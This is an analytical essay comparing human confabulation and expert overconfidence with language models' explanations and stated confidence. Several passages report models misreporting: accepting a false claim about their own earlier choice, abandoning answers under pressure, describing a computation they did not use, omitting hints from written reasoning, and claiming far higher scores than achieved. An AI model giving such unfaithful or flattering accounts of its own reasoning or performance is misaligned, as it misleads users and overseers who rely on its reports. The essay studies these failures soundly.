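In 2006 Johansson and colleagues looked for finer differences between 228 true explanations and 163 false ones, using new recordings from 80 people. They counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", fillers such as "um", silences of more than half a second within a sentence, and laughter. Some people gave short answers, averaging 20 words. The experimenter encouraged others to talk for up to a minute, and their answers averaged 97 words.

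| Per 100 words | Short, true | Short, false | Long, true | Long, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Fillers | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Silences | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Laughter | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. People hedged true explanations almost as much as false ones, so in calibration terms their hedges had little or no resolution.

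That does not prove that the cue is missing. Johansson and colleagues admit that a test of this kind can't confirm that two groups are the same, and seven of the eight comparisons in the table lean towards more hesitation in the false explanations. A larger study might find a weak cue. The methods could detect some differences, however, because the group's analysis of word use found more than twenty between men's and women's explanations. In the long answers, the true explanations also had slightly more nouns and positive adjectives than the false ones. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and neither would survive the usual correction for running many tests. Differences this small would be of very little use to a listener who hears a single explanation.

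### Whether people really miss the switch

Other groups have found that people seldom object at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who immediately noticed 16.9 percent of 160 switches. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports an immediate detection rate of about 10 percent among 87 adolescents. Later detection is much more common. By the end of the Singapore experiment, 75 percent of participants had reported a problem, and the adolescents' retrospective detection rate was 55 to 58 percent.

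How often people notice a switch also depends on the subject matter and the materials, so a single detection rate can't describe how people behave in general. Wu notes that when experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people objected to 33 to 50 percent of the switches. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34 percent of switches between neutral faces and 18 percent between sad ones.

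Researchers also dispute whether a participant who says nothing has missed the switch. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, point out that someone can notice it and stay silent. A skilful card trick makes this more likely, because a participant who insisted on her original choice would have to believe that a photograph had changed in front of her. She might also suspect the experimenter of trickery and be reluctant to say so.

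Grassi and colleagues ran two experiments, with 64 people in total, that used a computer instead of sleight of hand to switch pictures. Each person made 30 choices between pictures, and in eight of them the computer replaced the chosen picture with the rejected one. It showed the picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation, while an eye tracker measured the person's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after switches whether or not people reported anything, which the researchers call conclusive evidence that people detect switches without reporting them.

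"Conclusive" seems too strong. A wider pupil shows that the picture affected the person, but she may not have known it was the wrong one. The most important comparison also used data from few people, since only 11 in the first experiment had usable trials on switches they never reported. Evidence from 2005 points the other way. When Johansson and colleagues described such a switch to people who had noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have spotted it, which would be an odd claim from someone who had just seen one and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that the interviews ruled out fear of speaking up. Still, the interviewers had to ask pointed questions. If they had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one late detection.

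If Grassi and colleagues are right, many of these explanations are closer to bluffs than to confabulations, because the speaker knows something is wrong and gives a reason anyway. Both would sound equally assured to a listener, but a bluffer could give the right answer if asked again.

In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings changed by three points. People failed to notice about 41 percent of the changes. When the researchers said that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave the false rating in only 3 percent of trials. This suggests that most had not taken the false rating into memory, even though they had accepted it a few minutes earlier. A general warning seems to help less. In *Warnings to Counter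 Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 119 people who picked a face from a set eventually noticed 61 percent of switched faces, and warnings made them notice sooner but not more often.

### Telling models that they chose the other answer

Wu ran versions of the experiment on people and language models, using pairs of chatbot answers. Developers pay workers to compare such pairs and use their preferences to train models. Wu recruited 50 people online, gave each of them 20 pairs, and switched the chosen and rejected answers in four. After a switch, Wu showed the person the rejected answer on the next page, under a heading that labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it.

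People noticed only 9 percent of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer instead, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications after unnoticed switches were about as long as justifications of real choices and took about as long to write. But about 40 percent of participants showed some sign of awareness, in their justifications or in a questionnaire afterwards, so the objection from Grassi and colleagues applies to this experiment too.

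Fifteen models then compared 200 pairs of answers each. After a model chose an answer and gave its reasons, the experimenter replied as though it had chosen the other one and asked what made that answer stronger. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 preferred an answer because it steered the conversation towards practical steps. When told that it had preferred the other answer, it agreed and criticised its original choice as a confusing tangent.

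Most models did much better than that. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false statement in 1.5 percent of trials or fewer, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent. But the models still had their original choice and both answers in the conversation, whereas the participants saw one unlabeled answer and had nothing to compare it with. A model could correct the experimenter from that text alone, so the result doesn't show that models have better insight into their own preferences than people do.

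Wu tested this by having the models first answer with only a letter and no reasons. Acceptance of false statements then rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. It fell in one model, and six still caught nearly every false statement. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching, but that fits the four models whose acceptance rose better than it fits the six.

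Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model changed its answer in 91.4 percent of trials. This figure covers the thirteen models that received the correct version of the instructions. People in Wu's experiment faced no such pressure, so there is no human rate for comparison. Changing an answer under pressure is also a different fault from failing to notice that someone has misreported it, because a model that changes its answer may still have correct information about its first choice.

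### How models explain their own answers

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a false explanation by tracing the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply instead described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

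Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits this case well. The model had learned from human writing how people explain addition, and it gave that explanation instead of reporting its own calculation, much as the shoppers gave a commonly accepted reason for preferring a pair of stockings. However, this is a single example from an old model, so it shows only that a model's explanation can differ from its calculation.

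*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, measured how often models leave a known influence out of the reasoning they write before answering. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If the model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the researchers took this as evidence that it had used the hint, and checked whether its written reasoning said so. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

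This is close to the stockings experiment, in which the researchers also knew of an influence and checked whether anyone mentioned it. None of the shoppers did, while the models sometimes did. This doesn't show that the models are more candid, because a hint written into the prompt is much more conspicuous than the position of a pair of stockings, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report conspicuous, plausible causes. Leaving out a hint is also a less serious fault than inventing a reason, although an explanation that omits the decisive influence can mislead a reader just as badly.

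### Claiming to know things that don't exist

In another kind of test, researchers ask people how well they know a list of terms, some of them invented. Psychologists call it overclaiming when people say they know the invented ones. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for how much people actually knew.

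To test whether people were trying to impress the researchers, Atir and colleagues warned some participants in another experiment that the list would contain fictitious terms. Even after the warning, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology were more likely to claim familiarity with invented terms such as "meta-toxins". The group then made some participants feel knowledgeable about American geography by giving them an easy quiz. These participants claimed to know more about nonexistent places than those who had taken a hard quiz.

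These results make the edge of a person's knowledge a less reliable warning sign than Schneier and Sanders suggest, because people who feel expert may not know where their knowledge ends. But the participants only rated their familiarity on a scale and did not have to explain what the terms meant. Someone who claimed some familiarity with "annualized credit" may have combined two real terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a comparable test when it declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin.

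Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, asked for much more than a rating. One English-speaking non-expert wrote answers from memory, without consulting any source, to 212 questions that called for knowledge the writer lacked. They covered nine subjects, including medicine, law, finance and programming. Marín paired each answer with a correct one of similar length; the invented answers averaged 57 words. They followed three patterns:

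- On rules and procedures, the writer kept the vocabulary of the subject and got the facts wrong. An answer about Roth IRAs, a type of American retirement account, made up a flat 15 percent tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts at 65.
- On technical specifications, the writer kept the usual form of an explanation and filled it with the wrong content. GROUP BY, a database command that gathers rows sharing a value, became a way to divide a query among several computers.
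- On how things work, the writer borrowed a mechanism from a neighbouring topic. An answer about the gene-editing tool CRISPR described the correction of misfolded proteins when it should have described the cutting of DNA.

People's invented answers read much like a language model's errors. Marín also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions, then tried to separate true from false by measuring how close each answer was in meaning to the question. Human inventions were about as hard to catch as machine ones. The method picked out the true answer in 69 to 78 percent of pairs with a human invention and 73 to 76 percent of pairs with a machine one, depending on the software that converted the text into numbers. Guessing would succeed half the time. On a standard collection of model-generated falsehoods, the method succeeded 88 to 97 percent of the time.

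However, the writer had to answer every question and presumably knew that many of the answers were guesswork, and Claude was told to write something false. The comparison shows that a person can write fluent, detailed and wrong explanations as a model does, but not how often anyone does so without being asked. With only one writer, the three patterns might also be partly personal habit.

Two small studies of confabulation appear in a University of Vienna journal. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, prompts designed to make it confabulate, some of which rested on a false premise. Three cognitive science students judged 359 of its 608 replies, or 59 percent, to be confabulations. Because of how the prompts were designed, this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. No people answered the prompts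 for comparison. In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose comparing people with models. They plan to give people misleading cues about facts in long-term memory, record their accuracy and reaction times, and give models parallel tasks. They report no results yet.

### From volunteers to experts

Most of what people invented in these experiments was easy to make up and hard to contradict, such as a reason for liking a face, which needs no evidence. A false reference is harder to invent because it needs an author, a title and a date, and anyone can look it up. None of these experiments asked healthy volunteers for a source and left them free to say they had none, so the evidence that people readily invent reasons and claim false familiarity doesn't show that they readily invent court cases or journal articles. Marín's writer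 came closest by making up a tax rate, but only because the task required an answer. False references in print are more direct evidence about this kind of error.

None of the experiments tested professionals on their own work either. Expertise might protect them from confabulating. Johansson and colleagues note that people who know a subject well are usually better at noticing changes in a scene, and an engineer who had spent a week on a design would surely object if a colleague showed her a rival's drawing and said it was hers. Professionals also keep notes, which let them check what they decided and sometimes why. The volunteers saw two photographs for a few seconds and had little reason to care which one they had picked.

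Other findings point the opposite way. Atir and colleagues found more overclaiming among people who considered themselves knowledgeable. And if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, specialists can give more convincing explanations because their training has taught them more plausible causes. A doctor who made a diagnosis largely because she had seen a similar case that morning could explain it by citing textbook symptoms. The diagnosis might be correct and the symptoms real, and her colleagues would have no reason to doubt the explanation. A student with the same bias would probably give a less convincing explanation.

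## Specialists' confidence checked against outcomes

Researchers can often check specialists' judgments against what happened. They can compare a doctor's diagnosis with an autopsy, a lawyer's forecast with the verdict or settlement, and an executive's forecast with how the stock market later performed. If Schneier and Sanders are right about human mistakes, specialists should sound less sure in the cases they get wrong.

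Most of the errors in these records are misjudgements rather than confabulations. A doctor who mistakes one disease for another has usually reasoned from a real patient's symptoms. Her mistake still matters for the claim about warning signs, because the patient needs to know how far to rely on her whether she reasoned badly or made something up. But it doesn't show that specialists invent things, and there is much less evidence on whether they do.

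### Doctors' confidence in written cases

Researchers usually test doctors on written cases because each has an agreed answer. In one online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed two easier and two harder cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3 percent of the easier cases right and 5.8 percent of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors asked for fewer extra tests. Doctors asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they noticed the difficulty to some extent.

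Studies that use unusually difficult cases can make doctors look more overconfident than they are in practice. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, tried to avoid this by writing 60 vignettes about a common complaint, acute headache without an injury. Fifty-two French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists decided whether each patient needed urgent investigation. Half the vignettes contained at least one red flag, such as a stiff neck or a fever, and official guidelines determined the right answer. After each decision, the doctors rated their confidence on a scale from 50 percent, meaning a random guess, to certainty.

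The doctors were right 78.6 percent of the time, but their confidence averaged 87.5 percent, so they were overconfident by about nine points. They were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

| What the patient needed | What the doctor decided | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent investigation | Urgent (right) | 89.0% |
| No urgent investigation | Not urgent (right) | 87.7% |
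| Urgent investigation | Not urgent (wrong) | 84.2% |
| No urgent investigation | Urgent (wrong) | 81.7% |

Lakhlifi and colleagues conclude that doctors have relatively good insight into their own accuracy. They estimated how much of the information behind a decision also informed the doctor's confidence rating, and got a ratio of about 0.6, where 1 would mean all of it. But the typical doctor was only four points more confident when right than when wrong, and a patient would hardly notice whether a doctor was 89 or 84 percent sure. Doctors were also more confident when they failed to recognise an emergency, the more dangerous mistake, than when they raised a false alarm.

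The doctors' confidence was also a poor guide to which cases were difficult. In the typical vignette with a single red flag, 57.7 percent of the doctors answered correctly, compared with 87.5 percent when there were two or more. Their confidence did not differ significantly with the number of red flags.

A patient could use doctors' confidence to choose between them, or to decide which of one doctor's opinions to have checked. Confidence seems nearly useless for choosing between doctors. Lakhlifi and colleagues found no correlation between a doctor's average confidence and accuracy. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* reports that the average confidence of hospital doctors in training accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in their accuracy.

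Those residents did have a sense of which cases they were getting wrong. They rated the cases they misdiagnosed as more complex and reported spending more effort on them, and both differences were fairly large. But they were not significantly more likely to want to look something up when they were wrong (68 percent of cases) than when they were right (59 percent). A patient might therefore learn more by asking how difficult the diagnosis was than by asking how sure the doctor felt, although the experiment did not test this.

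In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10 across seven cases, while accuracy ranged from 35 to 70 percent. Participants were most confident about the case they most often got right, but they were more confident about the case that 35 percent got right than about another that 54 percent got right.

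Confidence was more informative in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma Detection*, where participants judged images of facial skin lesions. High-confidence answers were right 76 to 80 percent of the time in all four experience groups, and participants tended to be right where they were more confident. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies Chosen*, physiotherapists were also less confident on harder cases. Their confidence averaged 76 out of 100 on an easy case, where nearly all of them gave the same diagnosis, and about 62 on two harder cases, where no more than 44 percent gave the same diagnosis.

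Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared confidence with accuracy. They found that the two often did not match. Clinicians were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others, and those with more experience were not always better calibrated. Over half of the studies used vignettes, which may not reflect what happens on a ward. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

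### Certainty before death and findings after it

An autopsy can test a real patient's diagnosis. Of the 270 patients who died in a hospital's intensive care unit over two years, 126 had an autopsy. In *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001) grouped these 126 patients by how certain the diagnosis had been before death, and a panel of three specialists compared each diagnosis with the pathologist's findings. The figures below come from the researchers' conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001). The last column counts newly found conditions that would probably have changed the treatment.

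| Certainty before death | Autopsy fully confirmed the diagnosis | Autopsy found a fatal but potentially treatable error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 10.5% |

Podbregar and colleagues reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that certainty could not predict what the pathologist would find. That conclusion seems too strong for full confirmation. The percentages correspond to 35 of 58 patients, 12 of 30 and 13 of 38. A chi-squared test comparing only confirmed and unconfirmed diagnoses gives a p-value of about 0.03, so doctors' doubts probably carried some information. Certainty made little difference to the rate of treatable errors, but there were only 12 of these, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

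Even when the doctors had been completely certain, the autopsy found something new in about 40 percent of patients. These findings can include omissions, so the figure doesn't measure how often the doctors' statements were false. For example, a doctor can correctly diagnose pneumonia but miss a blood clot.

Autopsies also give a skewed sample, because doctors and families decide which patients have one. In this unit, they were more common among younger patients and in uncertain cases without chronic disease. In an earlier comparison, physicians said whether they would have requested an autopsy, which is one way of expressing doubt. The autopsies contradicted the main diagnosis in 15 percent of the cases where the physicians would have requested one and 14 percent of the cases where they would not.

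### Forecasts by lawyers, executives and political experts

Researchers need many forecasts to judge whether forecasters are well calibrated. If a lawyer gives her client a 70 percent chance of winning and the client loses, that loss alone doesn't show that her estimate was wrong.

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, collected such forecasts from 481 American lawyers. Each lawyer picked a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, stated the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimated the chance of achieving it. After the case ended, the researchers compared the result with the stated goal. On average, the lawyers had estimated a 64.3 percent chance of success, and 56.8 percent achieved their goal.

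The average error of seven or eight points understates how far off the lawyers were, because it combines errors in opposite directions. The most confident lawyers overestimated their chances the most, while the 65 least confident gave estimates that averaged 27 percent, and about 48 percent of them succeeded. The published averages imply that the other 416 estimated about 70 percent and succeeded about 58 percent of the time. The two groups therefore differed by 43 points in confidence but by only 10 points in success.

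| Lawyer's side | Mean estimate | Achieved the goal | Later claimed to have achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65.1% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Civil defendant | 65.1% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| Prosecution | 72.8% | 67.1% | 77.2% |
| Criminal defence | 50.1% | 43.7% | 60.1% |

The lawyers' confidence did reflect the broad difference between prosecuting and defending a criminal case. In civil cases, the two sides were equally confident, although their success rates differed by 11 points. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than the rest. Asking lawyers to list reasons they might fail didn't help either. The average estimate was 64.3 percent with or without this step, and 18 lawyers declined to give even one reason.

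Taking a side may contribute to lawyers' overconfidence. In experiments, students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute tend to overestimate the strength of their case. Practising lawyers also need to sound confident to attract and keep clients. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that this may affect what lawyers believe even when they are trying to be realistic.

These figures exclude 331 of the 859 lawyers who made a forecast, because their trials were postponed beyond the end of the study. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also summarise earlier research on Dutch criminal lawyers, which was somewhat more favourable. In that research, confident lawyers succeeded more often, and specialists were better calibrated than lawyers in general practice.

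The last column of the table shows a different kind of error, false statements by lawyers about their own past. The interviewers didn't remind the lawyers of their original goals, and 66.1 percent said they had achieved them, about nine percentage points more than had done so. The researchers had a written record that contradicted the false claims. Some lawyers may have misremembered, much as Bem and McConnell's essay writers gave a new opinion when asked for an old one. Others may have known they had fallen short and wanted to look successful, which would not be confabulation.

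Executives made larger errors when they forecast the stock market. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration* analysed more than 13,300 forecasts from executives over ten years. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the market's return 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the ranges did. Returns therefore fell outside the ranges more than three times as often as they should have. If returns followed a bell curve centred on the forecasts, the ranges were a little over a third as wide as they needed to be.

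When the market was more uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst in those periods. A wide range was therefore a valid warning sign, but it understated the danger. The 36 percent figure is less precise than the large number of forecasts suggests, because many executives were forecasting the same return, so a single crash could make hundreds of them wrong together.

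For a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades asking 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts did worse than if they had given each outcome an equal chance. Those the news media consulted most were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. This correlation doesn't show whether journalists seek out people who make bold predictions or attention makes experts bolder.

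### Why weather forecasters do better

Some professionals are well calibrated. Starting in the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied American weather forecasters, who routinely give a probability of rain. When the forecasters gave a 30 percent chance, it rained about 30 percent of the time, and their other probabilities were about as accurate. The forecasts also had resolution, because the forecasters varied their probabilities from day to day, so listeners could tell when a forecast was more likely to fail.

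In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, argued that experts develop reliable intuitions under two conditions. The subject must be regular enough for skilled people to predict, and the expert must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Without these conditions, an expert can still feel confident, because confidence depends largely on whether the available information forms a coherent story, and a coherent story can be wrong.

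Weather forecasters answer the same kind of question every day, write down a probability, and find out within a day or so whether it rained. A litigator may wait a year for a result, and the next case will differ in many ways. Settlements make a prediction harder to check, and about 59 percent of the cases that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues followed ended in one. Lawyers who misremember their goals also lose the feedback they do get. In that study, two-thirds of the lawyers who had missed their goal said they were pleased with the outcome.

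Doctors often receive no feedback on their diagnoses. A patient who gets worse may go to another hospital, and one who recovers may have had a different illness from the one the doctor treated. Aiyer and colleagues note that when doctors hear nothing, they can carry on as if they had been right. Autopsies could correct some of these mistakes, but a summary of *Clinical diagnoses and autopsy findings* (Tejerina, Esteban and Fernández-Segoviano, 2012) says that autopsies are increasingly uncommon in the United States, although half a century of autopsy studies shows a persistently high rate of important missed diagnoses.

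Feedback does not always make confidence a better guide to accuracy. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* describes an experiment in which only some interns received feedback. On easy cases, confidence accounted for 6 percent of the variation in accuracy without feedback, 11 percent with performance feedback, and 22 percent with information feedback. On difficult cases, it accounted for 1 or 2 percent in every group. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that feedback helped least on difficult cases, where a warning would have been most useful.

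The executives' forecasts also only partly fit Kahneman and Klein's account. The executives got clear feedback, since anyone can look up the market's return, but the market is very hard to predict. That difficulty excuses poor accuracy more easily than poor calibration, because an executive who knows that nobody can predict the market can give a wide range. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual chief financial officers who made repeated forecasts. The officers learned something from a miss and widened their ranges, but across 14,800 forecasts over 12 years the ranges were still far too narrow.

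Forecasting tournaments have had better results with questions harder than tomorrow's weather. From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which volunteers put probabilities on world events. A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that a short course in probabilistic reasoning improved the volunteers' accuracy. The organisers scored forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened. If an event didn't happen, a forecaster who had given it a 90 percent chance lost 0.81 points, compared with 0.36 for one who had said 60 percent. Kalai and colleagues similarly want tests of language models to penalise confident errors. However, the tournament's questions all had a deadline and a clear answer, and many questions that people bring to a lawyer or doctor have neither.

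### When testimony goes beyond the evidence

Apart from some lawyers' accounts of their own goals, these results concern errors of judgement. They support the weaker parallel between specialists and language models, that both can be wrong and sound almost as sure as when they are right. Support for the stronger parallel would have to come from specialists who state particular facts without evidence. The best-documented candidates are the FBI's hair examiners, who for decades compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and told juries what the comparison meant.

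The FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review FBI examiners' work on microscopic hair analysis after courts exonerated three men whose convictions had rested partly on such testimony. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), the government identified nearly 3,000 cases in which examiners might have submitted reports or testified, and the FBI had reviewed about 500 of them by March 2015. Examiners had given testimony that helped incriminate the defendant in 268 trials, and that testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96 percent. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in a laboratory report. The courts had sentenced at least 35 of the defendants to death, and nine had already been executed.

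The 96 percent figure is the share of trials with at least one erroneous statement, so most of what the examiners said in those trials may have been accurate, and many of the hairs may have come from the defendant. The review covered only cases in which hair evidence linked a defendant to a crime, and the 268 trials exclude those in which an examiner's testimony helped the defence. The figure therefore can't give an error rate for hair comparison in general, and the organisations said it would change as the review continued. But it does show that overstatement was routine in this kind of testimony, and this conclusion is more credible because the FBI reached it about its own staff.

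Some examiners claimed that a hair came from a particular person and nobody else. Wisconsin Watch (2017) explains that hairs are not distinctive enough to support this claim without DNA testing. Examiners who made it had real evidence, a visible similarity between two hairs, but seriously overestimated what it proved.

Other examiners told the jury how likely it was that the hair came from the defendant. Critics point out that the examiners had no sound basis for these figures, because no national database records how common different kinds of hair are. These figures are much closer to a model's invented citation, because they were precise and sounded technical but had no adequate source. They also differ from a mistaken diagnosis, where the doctor can point to the symptoms that misled her.

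The transcripts can't show what the examiners believed. An examiner who sincerely extrapolated from the hairs he had seen over his career would have overestimated what he could conclude from them. If he believed a figure that had no basis, he was confabulating, and if he knew he was guessing, he was bluffing. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015) reports that the errors favoured prosecutors in more than 95 percent of the trials reviewed. The review looked only at incriminating testimony, so it was bound to find mostly errors of that kind, and the pattern is weak evidence that examiners were deliberately helping the prosecution.

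The examiners also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Before the FBI began routine DNA testing of hair around 2000, examiners seldom had an independent way to check whether a match was right. A guilty verdict could look like confirmation even when their own testimony had helped produce it.

Examiners' errors could also spread through training, so they were less independent of one another than human errors might seem. Over 25 years, the FBI taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses that included some of the same flawed language. Two examiners in different states could have made the same unsupported claim because both had learned it from the FBI.

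## People and models given the same questions

The records of doctors, lawyers and hair examiners compare people's confidence with their accuracy, but no model answered the same questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people and chatbots did the same tasks and rated their own confidence. The people were Americans recruited online, who earned small bonuses for right answers. The chatbots ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 in late 2023 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025.

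After each answer, people and models said how likely it was to be right. At the end they estimated their total score, and in the last three studies they also predicted it after a practice round. Cash and colleagues measured calibration error as the distance between the estimated and actual totals, so overestimating by three counts the same as underestimating by three. For confidence in single answers, they used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Nobody earned anything by saying "I don't know", so the studies test stated confidence, not abstention.

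### Football, film awards and drawings

In the football study, 502 people each predicted a week of American professional games, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard made predictions once a week. People got 60.6 percent right and expected to get 58.7 percent, but those averages are close because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. The typical person's estimate was off by 15.7 points, compared with 9.4 for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Bard. AUROC was 0.52 for people, 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for Bard. Strong teams sometimes lose, which limits how well anyone's confidence can pick out the wrong predictions.

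The day before the 2024 Oscars, 106 people picked winners in nine categories with five nominees each. On average they got 3.65 right and predicted they would get 4.29. ChatGPT got 5.20 and predicted 5.83, while Gemini got 6.13 and predicted 6.13. Although Gemini's average prediction matched its score, its confidence separated right picks from wrong ones no better than people's did, with an AUROC of 0.58 for both. ChatGPT was slightly overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.75, so its confidence was a better guide to which picks to doubt. Each chatbot made its picks 15 times, but always for the same nine awards, so one surprise winner could change its result considerably.

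The drawing study used a game like Pictionary. People had 15 seconds to guess what each of 20 rough sketches showed, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash received the same sketches as image files. The table gives average scores for this study and the two trivia studies that followed it.

| Task | Who answered | Right | Predicted beforehand | Claimed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
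| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |
| 30 questions about a university | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 |
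| | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 |

Gemini's result on the sketches is the best evidence in these studies for Schneier and Sanders's view. It recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, yet afterwards it claimed to have got 14 right. A person who did that badly would almost certainly notice. Ordinary people also did reasonably well at the task, so nobody watching would have guessed that Gemini couldn't do it.

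Even so, Gemini tended to be more confident in its right guesses than in its wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.74, against 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT, and neither difference was statistically significant. Gemini's figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.85, because only about 28 of its 600 guesses were right. With so few right guesses, most of its confident ones were probably wrong, so its confidence was of little practical use to a user.

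In all three studies in the table, people lowered their estimate after doing the task. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet raised theirs every time, though sometimes only slightly. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how the task felt, such as how hard it was to recall an answer, and that models have no such experience. Claude Haiku doesn't fit this explanation, since it lowered its estimates in both of its studies and became better calibrated. The feeling of difficulty can also mislead people. After the trivia questions, they thought they had got fewer than ten out of 22 right, which is below the average score from tossing a coin.

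### Trivia that people could only guess at

Each trivia question asked whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, such as whether more than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The researchers chose facts that would take several steps to find online. The answers to the university questions couldn't be looked up, because they came from an unnamed university's unpublished data. One asked whether engineering courses received higher ratings from students than fine arts courses.

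Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC for each group in two ways. One pooled all the group's answers, and the other averaged separate figures for each person or model run.

| Task | People, pooled | Models, pooled | People, separately | Models, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Oscars | 0.58 | 0.58–0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77–0.83 |
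| Trivia | 0.50 | 0.48–0.65 | 0.55 | 0.57–0.66 |
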